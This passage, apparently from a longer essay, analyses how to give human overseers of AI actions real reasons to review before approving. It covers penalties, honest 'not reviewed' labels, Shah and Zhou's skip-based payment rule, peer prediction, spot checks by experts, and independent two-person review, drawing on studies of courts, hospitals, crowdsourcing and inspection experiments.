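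It would be hard to tell whether these changes worked. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* points out that without centralized reporting of sanctions, we can't tell whether larger ones deter lawyers. Some states are considering making the signature more specific. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), Texas has proposed that signers declare that their citations and quotations are not fabricated, and California's state bar has proposed an explicit duty to verify that cited authorities exist. With such wording, lawyers could no longer claim they didn't know about the duty, but they could still sign without checking as quickly as before.

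Courts often go easier on lawyers who admit their mistakes. Vaquill cites a Fifth Circuit case in which the judges ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that the amount would probably have been lower if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. At an approval gate, smaller penalties for overseers who promptly report their own mistakes could limit the damage and make failures easier to trace. The reduced penalty still has to be large enough to make reviewing worthwhile.

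### When the overseer cannot lose enough

Many overseers couldn't pay a $25,000 fine. Someone with savings of $4,000 can't lose more than that, and in the example a review would save them only $1.60 in expected penalties. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) treats the choice between fines and prison as a basic question, but prison isn't a realistic penalty for a careless click. An employer can put the overseer's job at risk instead. If the overseer earns $5,000 a month and would need five months to find similar work, being fired costs them about $25,000. Smaller penalties can also work if the principal makes them much more likely. If it plants errors in 5% of actions, a $250 fine for each one missed would be enough.

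Insurance also weakens a stake. If an insurer or employer pays 90% of the $25,000, a review saves the overseer only $1. The principal could forbid such cover, but a careful overseer who expects to lose $25,000 about once a year would then want much higher pay or a different job. An insurer may also do some of the principal's work by requiring evidence of review or raising the premium after a failure. Nobody can fully insure a reputation or a licence. British audit firms had been able to limit their partners' personal liability since 2001, so the improvement that Carcello and Li found may be due more to partners' concern for their reputations than to fear of losing their savings.

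The hold on an overseer needs a larger penalty when harm takes years to appear. Suppose a failure comes to light after three years, the overseer has a 30% chance of having moved beyond the principal's reach by then, and they discount future money at 20% a year, so that a dollar next year is worth 1/1.2 dollars to them today. The smallest sufficient penalty then rises from $25,000 to about $61,700. An employer could hold back part of the overseer's pay until the risk has passed, so that leaving doesn't remove the stake. But this won't put much money at stake for people on ordinary wages, and it may keep them in a job they want to leave. Immediate tests of the overseer's work seem more promising for actions whose effects take years to appear.

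### The moral crumple zone

All of these calculations assume that the overseer could have caught the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over what it did. She compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the blame they take protects the system and those who built it.

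Suppose an employer gives overseers ten seconds to review an action that takes ten minutes to check. A ten-second review catches almost nothing, so q is close to zero and no penalty can make reviewing worthwhile. The overseers can refuse everything, if the employer lets them, or approve everything and risk the penalty. The employer still gets a signature and someone to blame, and has less reason to fix the workload.

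Senior staff can also shift blame onto junior staff. In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) described a senior lawyer who responded to AI-invented citations by firing a newly hired lawyer who had helped prepare the brief. The senior lawyer did not explain why she had not checked the brief herself. She had also asked a local colleague to sign and file it, which exposed him to sanctions too.

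Courts differ on how to treat people in that colleague's position. The Wyoming court sanctioned a local lawyer who had never received the filing, reasoning that anyone who hasn't checked a document shouldn't sign it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a later Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third was the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

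If courts always followed the Delaware decision and excused late recipients, lawyers would have a reason to arrange to receive documents late. The Wyoming rule seems harsher, but it gives them a reason to insist on seeing documents in time. It is fair only if the signer can refuse. A lawyer with other clients usually can, but an employee whose manager counts refusals against them may not be able to.

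An employer that puts overseers' money, licences or jobs at stake to encourage review has to give them enough time to review each action, and the right to decline any they don't have time to check. Declining for lack of time should not count as a wrongful refusal. Some overseers will use this right to avoid work, so the employer should compare how long others take to check the declined actions with the time the schedule allows. If the checks take longer, the manager who set the schedule should carry part of the stake.

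## Letting overseers declare whether they reviewed

An overseer with no time to check an action can decline it, which holds up the work, or click "approve", which makes it look as if they checked it. Most approval gates offer no third option, even though some overseers would willingly admit that they hadn't checked. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring systems, argues that handing a decision to a person should involve a full procedure instead of a button marked "human review".

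A gate could have separate buttons for "reviewed", "partly reviewed" and "passed without review". In the earlier example with 1,000 actions, only 285 of 985 approvals (29%) followed a review. If overseers who hadn't looked said so nine times out of ten, only 70 of their 700 approvals would be labelled "reviewed", and about 80% of all "reviewed" labels would be genuine.

Programmers who work on the Linux operating system already attach different tags to proposed changes. In an email thread about a "reviewer's statement of oversight", Corbet (2007) proposed a document explaining the tags, especially what "Reviewed-by" means. A shared definition makes a false claim easier to recognize, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to be honest.

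### A menu with two labels

The principal can provide that reason by attaching different rewards and tests to the labels, which is a form of screening. Suppose the principal tests every approval marked "reviewed", perhaps with a question about what the action will change. The overseer earns $10 for passing and loses $20 for failing. An approval marked "not reviewed" isn't tested and earns nothing.

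An overseer who reviewed the action passes 95% of the time and can expect

0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $20 = $8.50

before counting their effort. If the review costs them $4, they come out $4.50 ahead, so they do the review and claim the label. If it costs $12, they would lose $3.50, so they choose "not reviewed". Someone who claims the label without looking passes half the time and can expect to lose $5, so they do better by admitting it.

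Letting overseers declare "not reviewed" can lead to fewer reviews. Passing a test instead of failing it is worth $30, so by the engagement condition, an overseer does better by reviewing than by faking if the review costs less than 0.45 × $30, or $13.50. If every approval counted as a claim to have reviewed, the overseer with the $12 review would do it, because they would lose $3.50 by reviewing and $5 by faking. If they can declare "not reviewed", they will do that instead, and the principal loses the review but learns that it didn't happen.

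The penalty has to be larger if people can often pass the test without looking. This table shows the smallest penalty that removes any gain from a false claim when the payment is still $10.

| Pass rate without a review | Smallest penalty | Most that a review can cost the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10 | $9.00 |
| 80% | $40 | $7.50 |
| 90% | $90 | $5.00 |
| 95% | $190 | $0 |

Careful overseers fail 5% of tests, so heavier penalties also discourage them from reviewing. In the last row, they pass no more often than other overseers, so the menu can't separate the two groups.

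### Testing one claim in ten

Testing every claim would take a lot of the principal's time. If the principal tests a random tenth of them and pays nothing for the rest, a genuine review earns an expected $0.85 instead of $8.50, less than the cost of even a $4 review. To restore the original incentives, the principal has to pay $100 for passing and charge $200 for failing.

The principal could instead pay $10 for every claim that doesn't fail a test. With the penalty still at $20, an overseer who never looked would fail on only one claim in 20 and earn an average of $8.50 per claim. The penalty would have to be $290 to turn this back into an average loss of $5 per claim. Under either arrangement, the difference between passing and failing a test has to grow tenfold, from $30 to $300.

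The second arrangement is easier to budget for, but careful overseers who claim 40 reviews a day would each lose $290 about once a week. They would still be well paid on average, though some would probably stop claiming reviews they had done.

### Double or nothing

People who label data online face a similar choice. Companies usually pay them by the task, which gives them a reason to guess when they don't know the answer. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposed letting workers skip questions they are unsure of. The company mixes in some questions whose answers it knows, without telling workers which they are, and bases a bonus on those. In an example with three such questions, the bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer. Skipping leaves it unchanged, and one wrong answer reduces it to zero.

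More generally, let T be the level of confidence above which the company wants an answer. A correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1/T, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. If a worker thinks they have a chance p of being right, answering multiplies their expected bonus by p/T, so they gain by answering only if p is above T. If a correct answer doubles the bonus, T is 1/2.

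Shah and Zhou assume that workers know how confident they are, that their confidence in each answer is independent of the others, and that they want the highest expected pay. They also have a version for workers who dislike risk. Their one requirement for the payment rule, which they call "no free lunch", is that a worker who gets every known question they attempt wrong receives only the minimum pay. They prove that theirs is the only rule that meets this requirement and always makes it best for workers to answer when their confidence is above T and skip when it is below.

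The proof uses a worker whose confidence is exactly T and who must therefore be indifferent between answering and skipping. The bonus for skipping then has to equal

T × (bonus if right) + (1 − T) × (bonus if wrong),

whatever happened on the other questions. A worker who gets one question wrong and skips the rest earns no bonus. If they answer one of the skipped questions instead, the weighted average of the two possible bonuses must also be zero, and since neither can be negative, both are zero. Repeating this step shows that one wrong answer always wipes out the bonus. When no answer is wrong, the formula makes each correct answer multiply the bonus by 1/T.

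An additive rule, which pays for each question separately, can also make honest skipping worthwhile, but it costs more. With a maximum payment of 80 cents and two possible answers to each question, someone who guesses at random earns an average of 40 cents under the additive rule and 10 cents under the doubling rule.

The two-label menu is a version of Shah and Zhou's rule with one test and a T of 2/3. Adding $20 to every payment doesn't change anyone's choice, so the principal could pay $20 for "not reviewed", $30 for passing and nothing for failing. A principal that can't fine its overseers would need a scheme like this. Shah and Zhou prove that if skipping every question earns only the minimum, no rule can make a worker who is unsure of everything skip everything, because guessing might earn them more and can't earn them less.

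Shah and Zhou tried the rule on nine tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and transcribing license plates, on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each task, 35 workers earned a fixed amount per correct answer and could not skip questions, 35 could skip under the new rule, and 35 could also state how confident they were. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, usually for the same or lower total pay. Skipping the hard questions would be enough to produce this result, so the researchers also combined several workers' answers by majority vote in the five multiple-choice tasks. Allowing workers to skip reduced errors in most of these comparisons, often by half or more.

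Workers paid under the ordinary rule couldn't skip, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment formula and how much from the "I'm not sure" button. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. They don't expect moderate changes in the payments to alter the results much, because workers used the scheme only briefly and for small sums.

Using the rule at an approval gate raises two further problems. If 99% of actions are good, an overseer can be 99% confident in approving without looking, so the tests need questions whose answers are hard to guess, like the one about the database migration. Multiplying the scores is also harsh over a long series of tests. An overseer who passes 95% of tests has only a 36% chance of passing 20 in a row, and one who suspects they have already failed has little reason to review the rest. Short batches would make a failure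 less likely and leave fewer actions to review after one.

### Adding "partly reviewed"

The third group in the experiment had a middle option. In the Golden Gate Bridge recognition task, a correct answer marked "absolutely sure" raised the bonus by 50%, and a wrong one reduced it to zero. An answer marked "moderately sure" raised the bonus by 40% if correct and halved it if wrong. With these numbers, a worker does best to skip a question when less than about 56% confident, choose "moderately sure" up to about 83%, and "absolutely sure" above that.

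A "partly reviewed" label could work the same way. Suppose overseers who choose it earn $5 if they pass a test and lose $6 if they fail, and that those who skimmed the action pass 70% of the time. The table gives their expected pay before subtracting anything for effort.

| What the overseer did | "Reviewed" | "Partly reviewed" | "Not reviewed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | $8.50 | $4.45 | $0 |
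| Partial review | $1.00 | $1.70 | $0 |
| No review | −$5.00 | −$0.50 | $0 |

The honest label pays best in every row, but the middle label can lead people to do partial reviews instead of full ones. An overseer who would spend $8 on a full review or $1 on a partial one nets $0.50 from the first and $0.70 from the second, so adding the label makes this person less thorough. The middle label would be more useful if overseers also had to state which part they checked, because someone else could then check the rest.

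### Why some people check and others don't

Overseers will choose different labels partly because they differ in skill. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system unchecked, or hand it over and check the result. A worker with checking skill α who puts in effort s, on a scale from 0 to 1, catches a share

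1 − 1/(1 + 2αs)

of the AI system's errors in their main example. The worker weighs the benefit of success against the cost of the work, and so chooses how much to check. The AI system succeeds 65% of the time. For a worker who is moderately efficient at doing the task by hand, the best choices are as follows.

| Checking skill (α) | Effort spent on checking | AI errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% |
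| 0.2 | 0.15 | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 23% |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 45% |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 58% |

People with little skill don't check because they would find so few errors per hour. Checking becomes worthwhile at a skill of about 0.18, and just above that point, a small difference in skill leads to a large difference in effort. The most skilled people spend slightly less effort than those with a skill of 0.6 but still catch more errors.

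Huang and colleagues emphasize that a small difference in checking skill can also change behavior abruptly. A worker who is more efficient at the task does it by hand if their checking skill is just under 0.35, but hands it to the AI and puts in a checking effort of about 0.75 if their skill is just above that. Both workers are doing what is best for them given their skill, rather than being lazy or biased. Better AI also discourages checking. If the AI system succeeded 90% of the time instead of 65%, the worker in the table would need a skill of about 0.63 before checking was worthwhile.

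Directly rewarding effort encourages more people to check. In the example, a reward that offsets a fifth of the effort of checking lowers the required skill from about 0.18 to 0.14. But this assumes the employer can see how much effort people put in. A principal at an approval gate usually can't, though a label backed by a test is a rough substitute for seeing it.

Huang and colleagues apply the model to data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases, which they present as an illustration and not a test of the model. The clinician matched the experts on every diagnosis in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with AI, while the AI system alone did so in 36.8%. The last two figures differ by a single case, and the estimate of the clinician's checking skill depends on that difference.

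The "not reviewed" label is valuable when overseers differ in skill, because the principal can send the action to someone who can check it more easily. If a review would take $12 of a web developer's time but only $4 of a database specialist's, handing it over saves $8, minus the cost of arranging the handover. But overseers will tend to keep the quick reviews and pass on the slow ones, so the specialist will receive the most difficult actions and should be paid accordingly.

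### Keeping "not reviewed" safe to say

An overseer who lies in the two-label menu can expect to lose $5. If telling the truth leads to a larger loss, perhaps because the action then waits and the overseer misses a deadline, an overseer who hasn't looked does better by lying. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) derives the same condition for people who break the law. They report themselves only if the penalty for admitting it is no higher than the expected penalty for staying silent.

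The principal can therefore charge overseers for declaring "not reviewed." A $4 charge would persuade the overseer with the $12 review to do it, since they would lose $3.50 by reviewing and $4 by admitting they hadn't. An overseer with a $15 review would still tell the truth, because lying would cost them $5. If the charge rose to $6, that overseer would start lying. A principal who doesn't know exactly what lying costs each overseer is safer with no charge.

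Angelucci and Han's model of corporate crime also shows advantages to leniency. Giving employees who report themselves a lower penalty than they could expect if they stayed silent increases deterrence without more audits. If the employees are neutral about risk, the best policy is full amnesty.

Kaplow and Shavell point out that the authority doesn't need to investigate people who have already confessed. If overseers mark 120 of 200 approvals "not reviewed", the principal has only 80 claims of review to test. The principal can then test a tenth of them with 8 tests instead of 20, or do 20 tests and cover a quarter of them.

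The principal also has to decide what happens to an action the overseer marks as unreviewed. If it runs, the label is accurate but the gate provides no protection. If it always waits, colleagues will press the overseer to choose a different label. Harmless or reversible actions can run within limits set in advance, as *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends for routine work, and the rest can go to another reviewer or an automated check. In the branch-deletion example, the system could save a copy of every matching branch before running an unreviewed command.

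*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests a similar rule based on time. If an action has to happen before a competent reviewer could finish checking it, the system should handle it within preset limits rather than queue it for human review. Where the law requires human review, as it does in many US states for medical insurance denials, the action has to wait until the review is finished.

Overseers also need to know who is responsible if an unreviewed action does damage. If the blame falls on overseers who honestly declare that they didn't review an action, they will stop declaring it. Responsibility should fall on whoever decided that such actions could run without review.

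### Organizations that need every box ticked

The US Army shows what can happen when people can't safely admit they haven't done something. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) cites a 2002 study which found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. In 2012, Army inspectors visited 16 locations and found no companies that could complete all the training and administrative tasks required in the cycle that prepares units for deployment.

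Reporting the shortfall was seldom a real option. According to Wong and Gerras, officers had to decide which requirements to meet and which to merely report as met, and many became "ethically numb" about signing false reports. War on the Rocks' *Lying to Ourselves*, a commentary on the study, adds that an officer who honestly reports less than 100% may destroy their career. Wong and Gerras based their account on discussions with scores of officers, so it doesn't establish how common false reports are. But the arithmetic alone means any commander who reported completing all 297 days was wrong.

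"Lying to Ourselves" recommends imposing fewer requirements on units and accepting reports of only 85% compliance in some areas. That is close to the 86% of required training days that a commander could have completed in the 2002 study.

Hospitals seem to tolerate gaps more readily. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* found that staff at one hospital put the mandatory checklist in the patient's chart in 93% of cases, but only 22% of checklists were complete. This is poor compliance, but the blanks are informative. The paper cites earlier research in which patients with completed checklists had less than half the odds of dying, while those with incomplete ones had no clear benefit. That difference may be partly because staff skip items in emergencies. If the hospital insisted on full checklists, staff might tick the remaining boxes without doing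 the checks, and researchers could no longer make this comparison.

A principal can estimate how many "not reviewed" labels to expect from an honest overseer. An overseer who receives 200 prompts a day, each needing a five-minute review, can review at most 96 in eight hours. If this overseer marks all 200 "reviewed", at least 104 of the labels are false. A principal who wants a larger share of the prompts reviewed has to send fewer prompts or hire more overseers.

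## Comparing the answers of independent reviewers

A principal with enough overseers can have two of them check the same action. If each catches 80% of errors and they work independently, only 4% of errors (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If both simply follow the AI system's recommendation, every bad action it recommends gets through.

Most pairs fall in between, because an error that is hard for one person to see is often hard for another. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, about 12% of errors get past both. Correlation matters even more in larger groups. The simulations in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) include panels of 14 advisers that are each right 70% of the time. Independent advisers would all be wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2, this happens on one in 2,000, and with 0.5, on one in 66.

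*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that three AI reviewers of the same scientific paper also tended to make much the same criticisms, so a second or third reviewer often added little.

If nobody knows the right answer, the principal can only compare the overseers' answers with each other.

### Why paying for agreement backfires

If the principal pays reviewers whenever their answers match, two reviewers who copy the AI earn more for less work than two careful ones. The two who copy always agree. Two careful reviewers who are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question agree 82% of the time, because they are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time.

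An overseer can match a colleague's answers more often by skipping the review, even when the colleague is honest. If 1% of actions are bad, a colleague who is right 90% of the time approves 89.2% of all actions. An overseer who approves everything unread matches this colleague 89.2% of the time, while one who reviews and is also right 90% of the time matches 82% of the time. In the engagement condition, s_R is then lower than s_N, so no reward can make reviewing worthwhile.

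### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards people for how well their answer predicts a colleague's answer, instead of for matching it. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) illustrates it with a product that is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product gives 85% of buyers a good experience, and a poor one gives 45%. A buyer who had a bad experience should still think the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good one, so if a website paid her for matching the next review, she would hide her bad experience.

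Peer prediction avoids this in three steps:

1. Each buyer privately reports her experience.
2. The website uses her report to calculate the chance that another buyer will report a good experience. This is 71% if she reported a good experience and 54% if she reported a bad one.
3. The website scores this forecast against the other buyer's report, using a proper scoring rule.

Miller and colleagues compute the score as the logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to the actual outcome. A buyer who had a bad experience can expect a score of −0.69 if she reports it and −0.75 if she lies. The website can scale the scores up to cover the effort of reviewing and add a constant to make them positive.

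The buyer doesn't have to calculate anything, but the website's operator has to know the probabilities in advance. Honesty also earns a buyer the best average score only if the other buyers are honest. If everyone always reports a good experience, each scores about −0.34, which is higher than the average of −0.63 when everyone tells the truth.

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) removed the need to know the probabilities. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Answers score well if they are more common than the group predicted. For example, if overseers predict on average that 5% of them will reject an action but 12% do, those who rejected it score well despite being in the minority.

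However, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that this method needs a very large number of respondents to guarantee honesty. An approval gate may have only two reviewers. Dasgupta and Ghosh add that a later version works for small groups but pays the maximum when everyone blindly gives the same answer. Lehmann (2024), reviewing the methods proposed since Prelec's, suggests that simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

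### Subtracting agreement that takes no effort

Dasgupta and Ghosh's own method compares answers across several actions. In its simplest version, an overseer gains a point for agreeing with a colleague about the same action and loses a point if their answers about two different actions match. An overseer who approves everything matches the colleague equally often in both comparisons, so the points cancel out on average. Two careful overseers agree more often about the same action than about different ones, because both respond to what the action does.

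The table applies this to two reviewers who are each right 90% of the time and whose reviews cost them $9.

| Share of actions that are bad | Agreement on the same action | Agreement on different actions | Average points | Smallest payment per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 50% | 0.32 | $28 |
| 10% | 82% | 70.5% | 0.115 | $78 |
| 1% | 82% | 80.7% | 0.0127 | $710 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 81.9% | 0.0013 | $7,038 |

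In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, no equilibrium pays overseers more than the one in which everyone reviews carefully and reports honestly. But when errors are rare, each point is worth a lot of money. At a 1% error rate, a point is worth $710, so an overseer who earns only $9 per action on average sometimes loses $710 on a single action through bad luck. The principal can prevent losses by adding a point to every score, which costs another $710 per overseer for each action.

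### When everyone can see the same cheap signal

The method assumes that overseers who skip the work have nothing else to base matching answers on. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that such overseers usually have something else to use. Students who grade each other's essays, for example, can count grammatical mistakes without following the argument. If they all grade this way, their marks agree on the same essay and differ between essays, just as careful marks would.

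At an approval gate, the AI's recommendation can play the same role. Suppose that 10% of actions are bad, and that an AI checker flags 10% of actions for reasons unrelated to whether they are bad. Overseers who reject whatever it flags always agree with each other when they judge the same action, and agree 82% of the time when they judge different actions, so they score 0.18 points on average. Careful reviewers average 0.115. An overseer who switches to careful review while colleagues keep copying the checker averages zero.

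Gao and colleagues prove that no scoring formula can always stop overseers from preferring to copy a low-effort signal if the formula uses only their reports and has to work without advance knowledge of the reports' statistical pattern. If the signal happens to follow the same pattern as careful judgments, the formula scores both the same, and every overseer prefers copying because it takes less effort. The theorem shows that such cases exist for every formula of this kind, not that copying is always the better choice.

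Their alternative is to have a trusted expert check a random share of the actions. Overseers earn a reward for agreeing with the expert on those actions and a fixed amount on the rest. Planted errors work in much the same way, except that the principal knows the answer in advance.

Gao and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of schemes, adding peer prediction never reduces the number of expert checks needed and can increase it. In the example, suppose each point is worth $625 and the expert is always right. On actions the expert checks, a careful overseer averages 0.144 points, or $90, and one who copies the flags averages zero.

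| Payment on actions the expert doesn't check | Share the expert must check | What this achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | 10% | Each overseer does better by reviewing, whatever the others do |
| Peer prediction | 38% | Overseers do better if all review than if all copy |
| Peer prediction | 60% | An overseer does better by reviewing even if the others copy |

Peer prediction makes things worse here because it rewards copying on every action the expert doesn't check. The expert checks then have to outweigh both that reward and the effort of reviewing.

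Dasgupta and Ghosh considered random checks and dismissed them as too wasteful at the scale needed. Gao and colleagues' result shows only that peer prediction may not reduce the need for checks, which could still be expensive. They treat rewards as free, as grades or points might be, so they compare the number of checks and not the total cost. Still, they report that their own spot-checking system worked well over three years in a large class. They describe the experimental evidence on peer prediction as mixed, since several studies found honest reports but another found that participants coordinated on uninformative answers.

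If the AI's recommendation is as accurate as a careful review, even spot checks can't make reviewing worth the reviewer's effort. But then the principal has little reason to want the review.

### Adjusting for copied AI answers

Researchers who pay people online to label data already face this problem. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, and 44% had seen workers use AI language models for tasks meant to collect human writing. Nearly all of those researchers had expected it, but half were unsure what precautions to take.

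*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction to detect copying in multiple-choice tasks. The person collecting the data asks a language model the same questions and groups the questions by the model's answer. Within each group, two workers gain points when their answers to the same question match and lose points when their answers to different questions match. If both workers copy the model's answers, they give the same answer to every question in a group, so the points they gain and lose cancel out.

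In the approval-gate example, the principal would compare flagged actions only with other flagged actions, and unflagged ones only with other unflagged ones. The average score for copying the flags would fall from 0.18 to zero, while careful reviewers would still score 0.115.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. In one, five workers judged whether each of 3,459 social media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, two ordinary labelers and two experts chose between AI-written answers in 10,461 comparisons. The researchers replaced some workers with simulated cheaters, who copied a language model, answered at random or usually gave the most common answer. They then measured how often a genuine worker would outscore a cheater.

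When the simulated copiers used GPT-4, this happened 85% of the time on the comparisons between AI answers, compared with 70% for the best of four other methods. On the hateful-comment labels, the figures were 85% and 84%, so the adjustment hardly helped. Its advantage was clearer when many workers copied. Older methods often did better when the cheaters guessed or favored the common answer.

The method worked best when the researchers queried the same model that the cheaters had copied. Answers from different models shared patterns that the adjustment didn't remove. The method may also fail against someone who forms their own judgment and then blends it with the AI's. Some genuine workers scored below the average cheater, so a low score alone would be a poor reason to dismiss anyone.

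Rare errors are also still a problem. If only 1% of the actions that the AI recommends are bad, two careful reviewers average about 0.013 points on the recommended actions, even after the adjustment. The principal would need many shared actions to distinguish that average from zero.

### Monitoring people who compare AI answers

AI companies also pay people to say which of two AI-written answers they prefer, and use the results to train models. A careful annotator can disagree with an expert just because their tastes differ. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many answers an expert would have to check to tell careful annotators from less careful ones. On three of four real datasets, even an ideal test needed about 100 to 500 answers per annotator. A company that ran this test every week would do about as well to have the experts annotate the answers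 themselves.

Liu and colleagues suggest showing annotators some questions twice. In their model, annotators answer carefully on a share η of questions and flip a coin on the rest. If careful annotators still answer at random on a share δ of questions, the chance of getting the same answer twice is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

If δ is 0.1, an annotator who is always careful gives the same answer 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of questions does so 86% of the time. Comparing annotators with an expert can produce a much smaller difference. When most choices are close, the first annotator might agree with the expert 60% of the time and the second 58%.

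Repeating actions to test an overseer's consistency would work badly at an approval gate, because an overseer who always approves would pass, as would one who copies an AI that always gives the same answer. Approval decisions also have right answers more often than matters of taste do. For example, if a script archives customers with store credit when it shouldn't, an expert can show that approving it was a mistake.

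The researchers also compared two ways of paying annotators: a bonus for passing a threshold, and pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Both give the company less than it would get if it could observe quality perfectly. Checking four times as many answers cuts this shortfall by about three-quarters under steadily rising pay, but by only a little more than half under a threshold bonus. This result is theoretical and assumes that annotators respond to pay as the model predicts.

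### Leaving the work to a colleague

A second overseer can give the first one less reason to check. In the earlier example with stakes, where the principal traced half of all failures, a $25,000 penalty was just enough to make reviewing worthwhile. If a colleague independently catches 80% of bad actions, an overseer's own review prevents a failure only in the 20% of cases the colleague misses, so the penalty must be five times as large, or $125,000.

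The principal can reverse this effect by recording each overseer's answer separately and investigating every disagreement. If one overseer catches an error, the disagreement exposes the colleague who approved it. The chance of tracing a wrong approval rises from 50% to 90%, and the required penalty falls to about $13,900. This works only if the overseer's colleague actually reviews the action and the overseers don't copy each other.

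In hospitals, a second check can easily lose its independence. IVTEAM's *Double checking and medication administration errors full text* reproduces the abstract of an observational study of children's medication by Westbrook and colleagues. Nurses nearly always performed the required double checks, but rarely independently. Often one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check, and these "primed" checks reduced neither the number nor the severity of errors compared with a single check. Double checks took 6.4 minutes on average.

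The same study found fewer and less serious errors when nurses double-checked without being required to, according to PSL Hub's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. Nurses may check more carefully when the check is voluntary, or those who choose to check may be more careful in general.

In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, double checks could have caught 29 errors but caught none. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error. Checking is hard in a simulated emergency, but a principal who saw only the completed checks would have learned nothing about these errors.

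*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies and cites earlier reviews that found too little evidence to say whether double checks reduce medication errors. It notes that two checkers may each rely on the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. Many studies treat a second check as done if it was recorded, so it is hard to tell whether double-checking itself fails or people don't do it properly.

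Software teams have a related problem when they ask a whole group to review a change, because everyone can assume that someone else will do it. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) found that randomly assigning one of the three most suitable reviewers largely solved this, and that reviews of other changes didn't take significantly longer. Assigning a reviewer makes it clear who should review the change, but doesn't show how carefully they review it.

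### What happens when reviewers can't see each other's answers

Laboratory experiments make it easier to separate reduced effort from other causes. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search simulated mammograms for a rare letter E among similar shapes. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. When partners couldn't see each other's marks, nobody reduced their effort. The pairs found 71% of targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. Two people working independently at the solo rate would together find about 64%.

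In another experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors spent 8.9. However, they didn't search significantly less than people working alone, and they made fewer false alarms than either group. In the final part, where the supposed partner missed every target, pairs still found 67% of targets. Cymek concludes that neither arrangement was clearly better overall.

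People may rely on a partner more when they have other work to do. Cymek cites an experiment in a simulated chemical plant in which second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's results greatly reduced their checking while doing other tasks. In another simulation, pairs who monitored an automated system at the same time didn't check significantly more of its decisions in total than one person working alone. An overseer who answers prompts while writing code may have more in common with the people in these simulations than with someone searching images without interruption.

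Inspecting something after a machine has checked it can also reduce people's attention in ways that activity traces don't show. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to inspect images of circuit boards for defects. Half saw marks from a robot that had supposedly inspected the boards first. Of the five defects the robot missed, these students found an average of 3.3, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups took their time and inspected nearly all of each board. The researchers suggest that people working with the robot looked at the same areas less attentively.

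*Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues that people and AI systems should judge cases separately, because people who see the AI's advice first can't distinguish good advice from bad well enough and rely on it too little overall. The paper concludes that separate judgments are better in almost all practical uses involving trained decision-makers.

### Rules for a two-person approval

These findings support three rules for an approval gate:

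- **Separate views.** Each overseer should work from the action itself, without the AI's recommendation or a colleague's notes. For the database migration, one could read the script while the other examined the customers it moved on a test copy. They would then be less likely to miss the same error.
- **No sight of the first decision.** The system should hide each answer, including whether the first overseer has approved, until both overseers have committed to theirs. Cymek's results are mixed on whether this improves detection, but an answer that someone could have copied is poor evidence of review.
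- **Random pairing.** The system should choose the second overseer at random from those qualified to check the action, and shouldn't reveal their identity beforehand. With 20 qualified overseers, two friends who agreed to approve each other's work would meet on only about one in 19 of their reviews.

The principal must also decide what happens when the overseers disagree. If either can block an action, the pair will catch more errors but also stop more good actions. In Cymek's experiment with hidden answers, pairs averaged 3.0 false alarms over 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. Sending disagreements to a third person can reduce unnecessary blocks. The principal should still keep the original answers, since an overseer who repeatedly approves errors that others catch may not be reviewing the actions.

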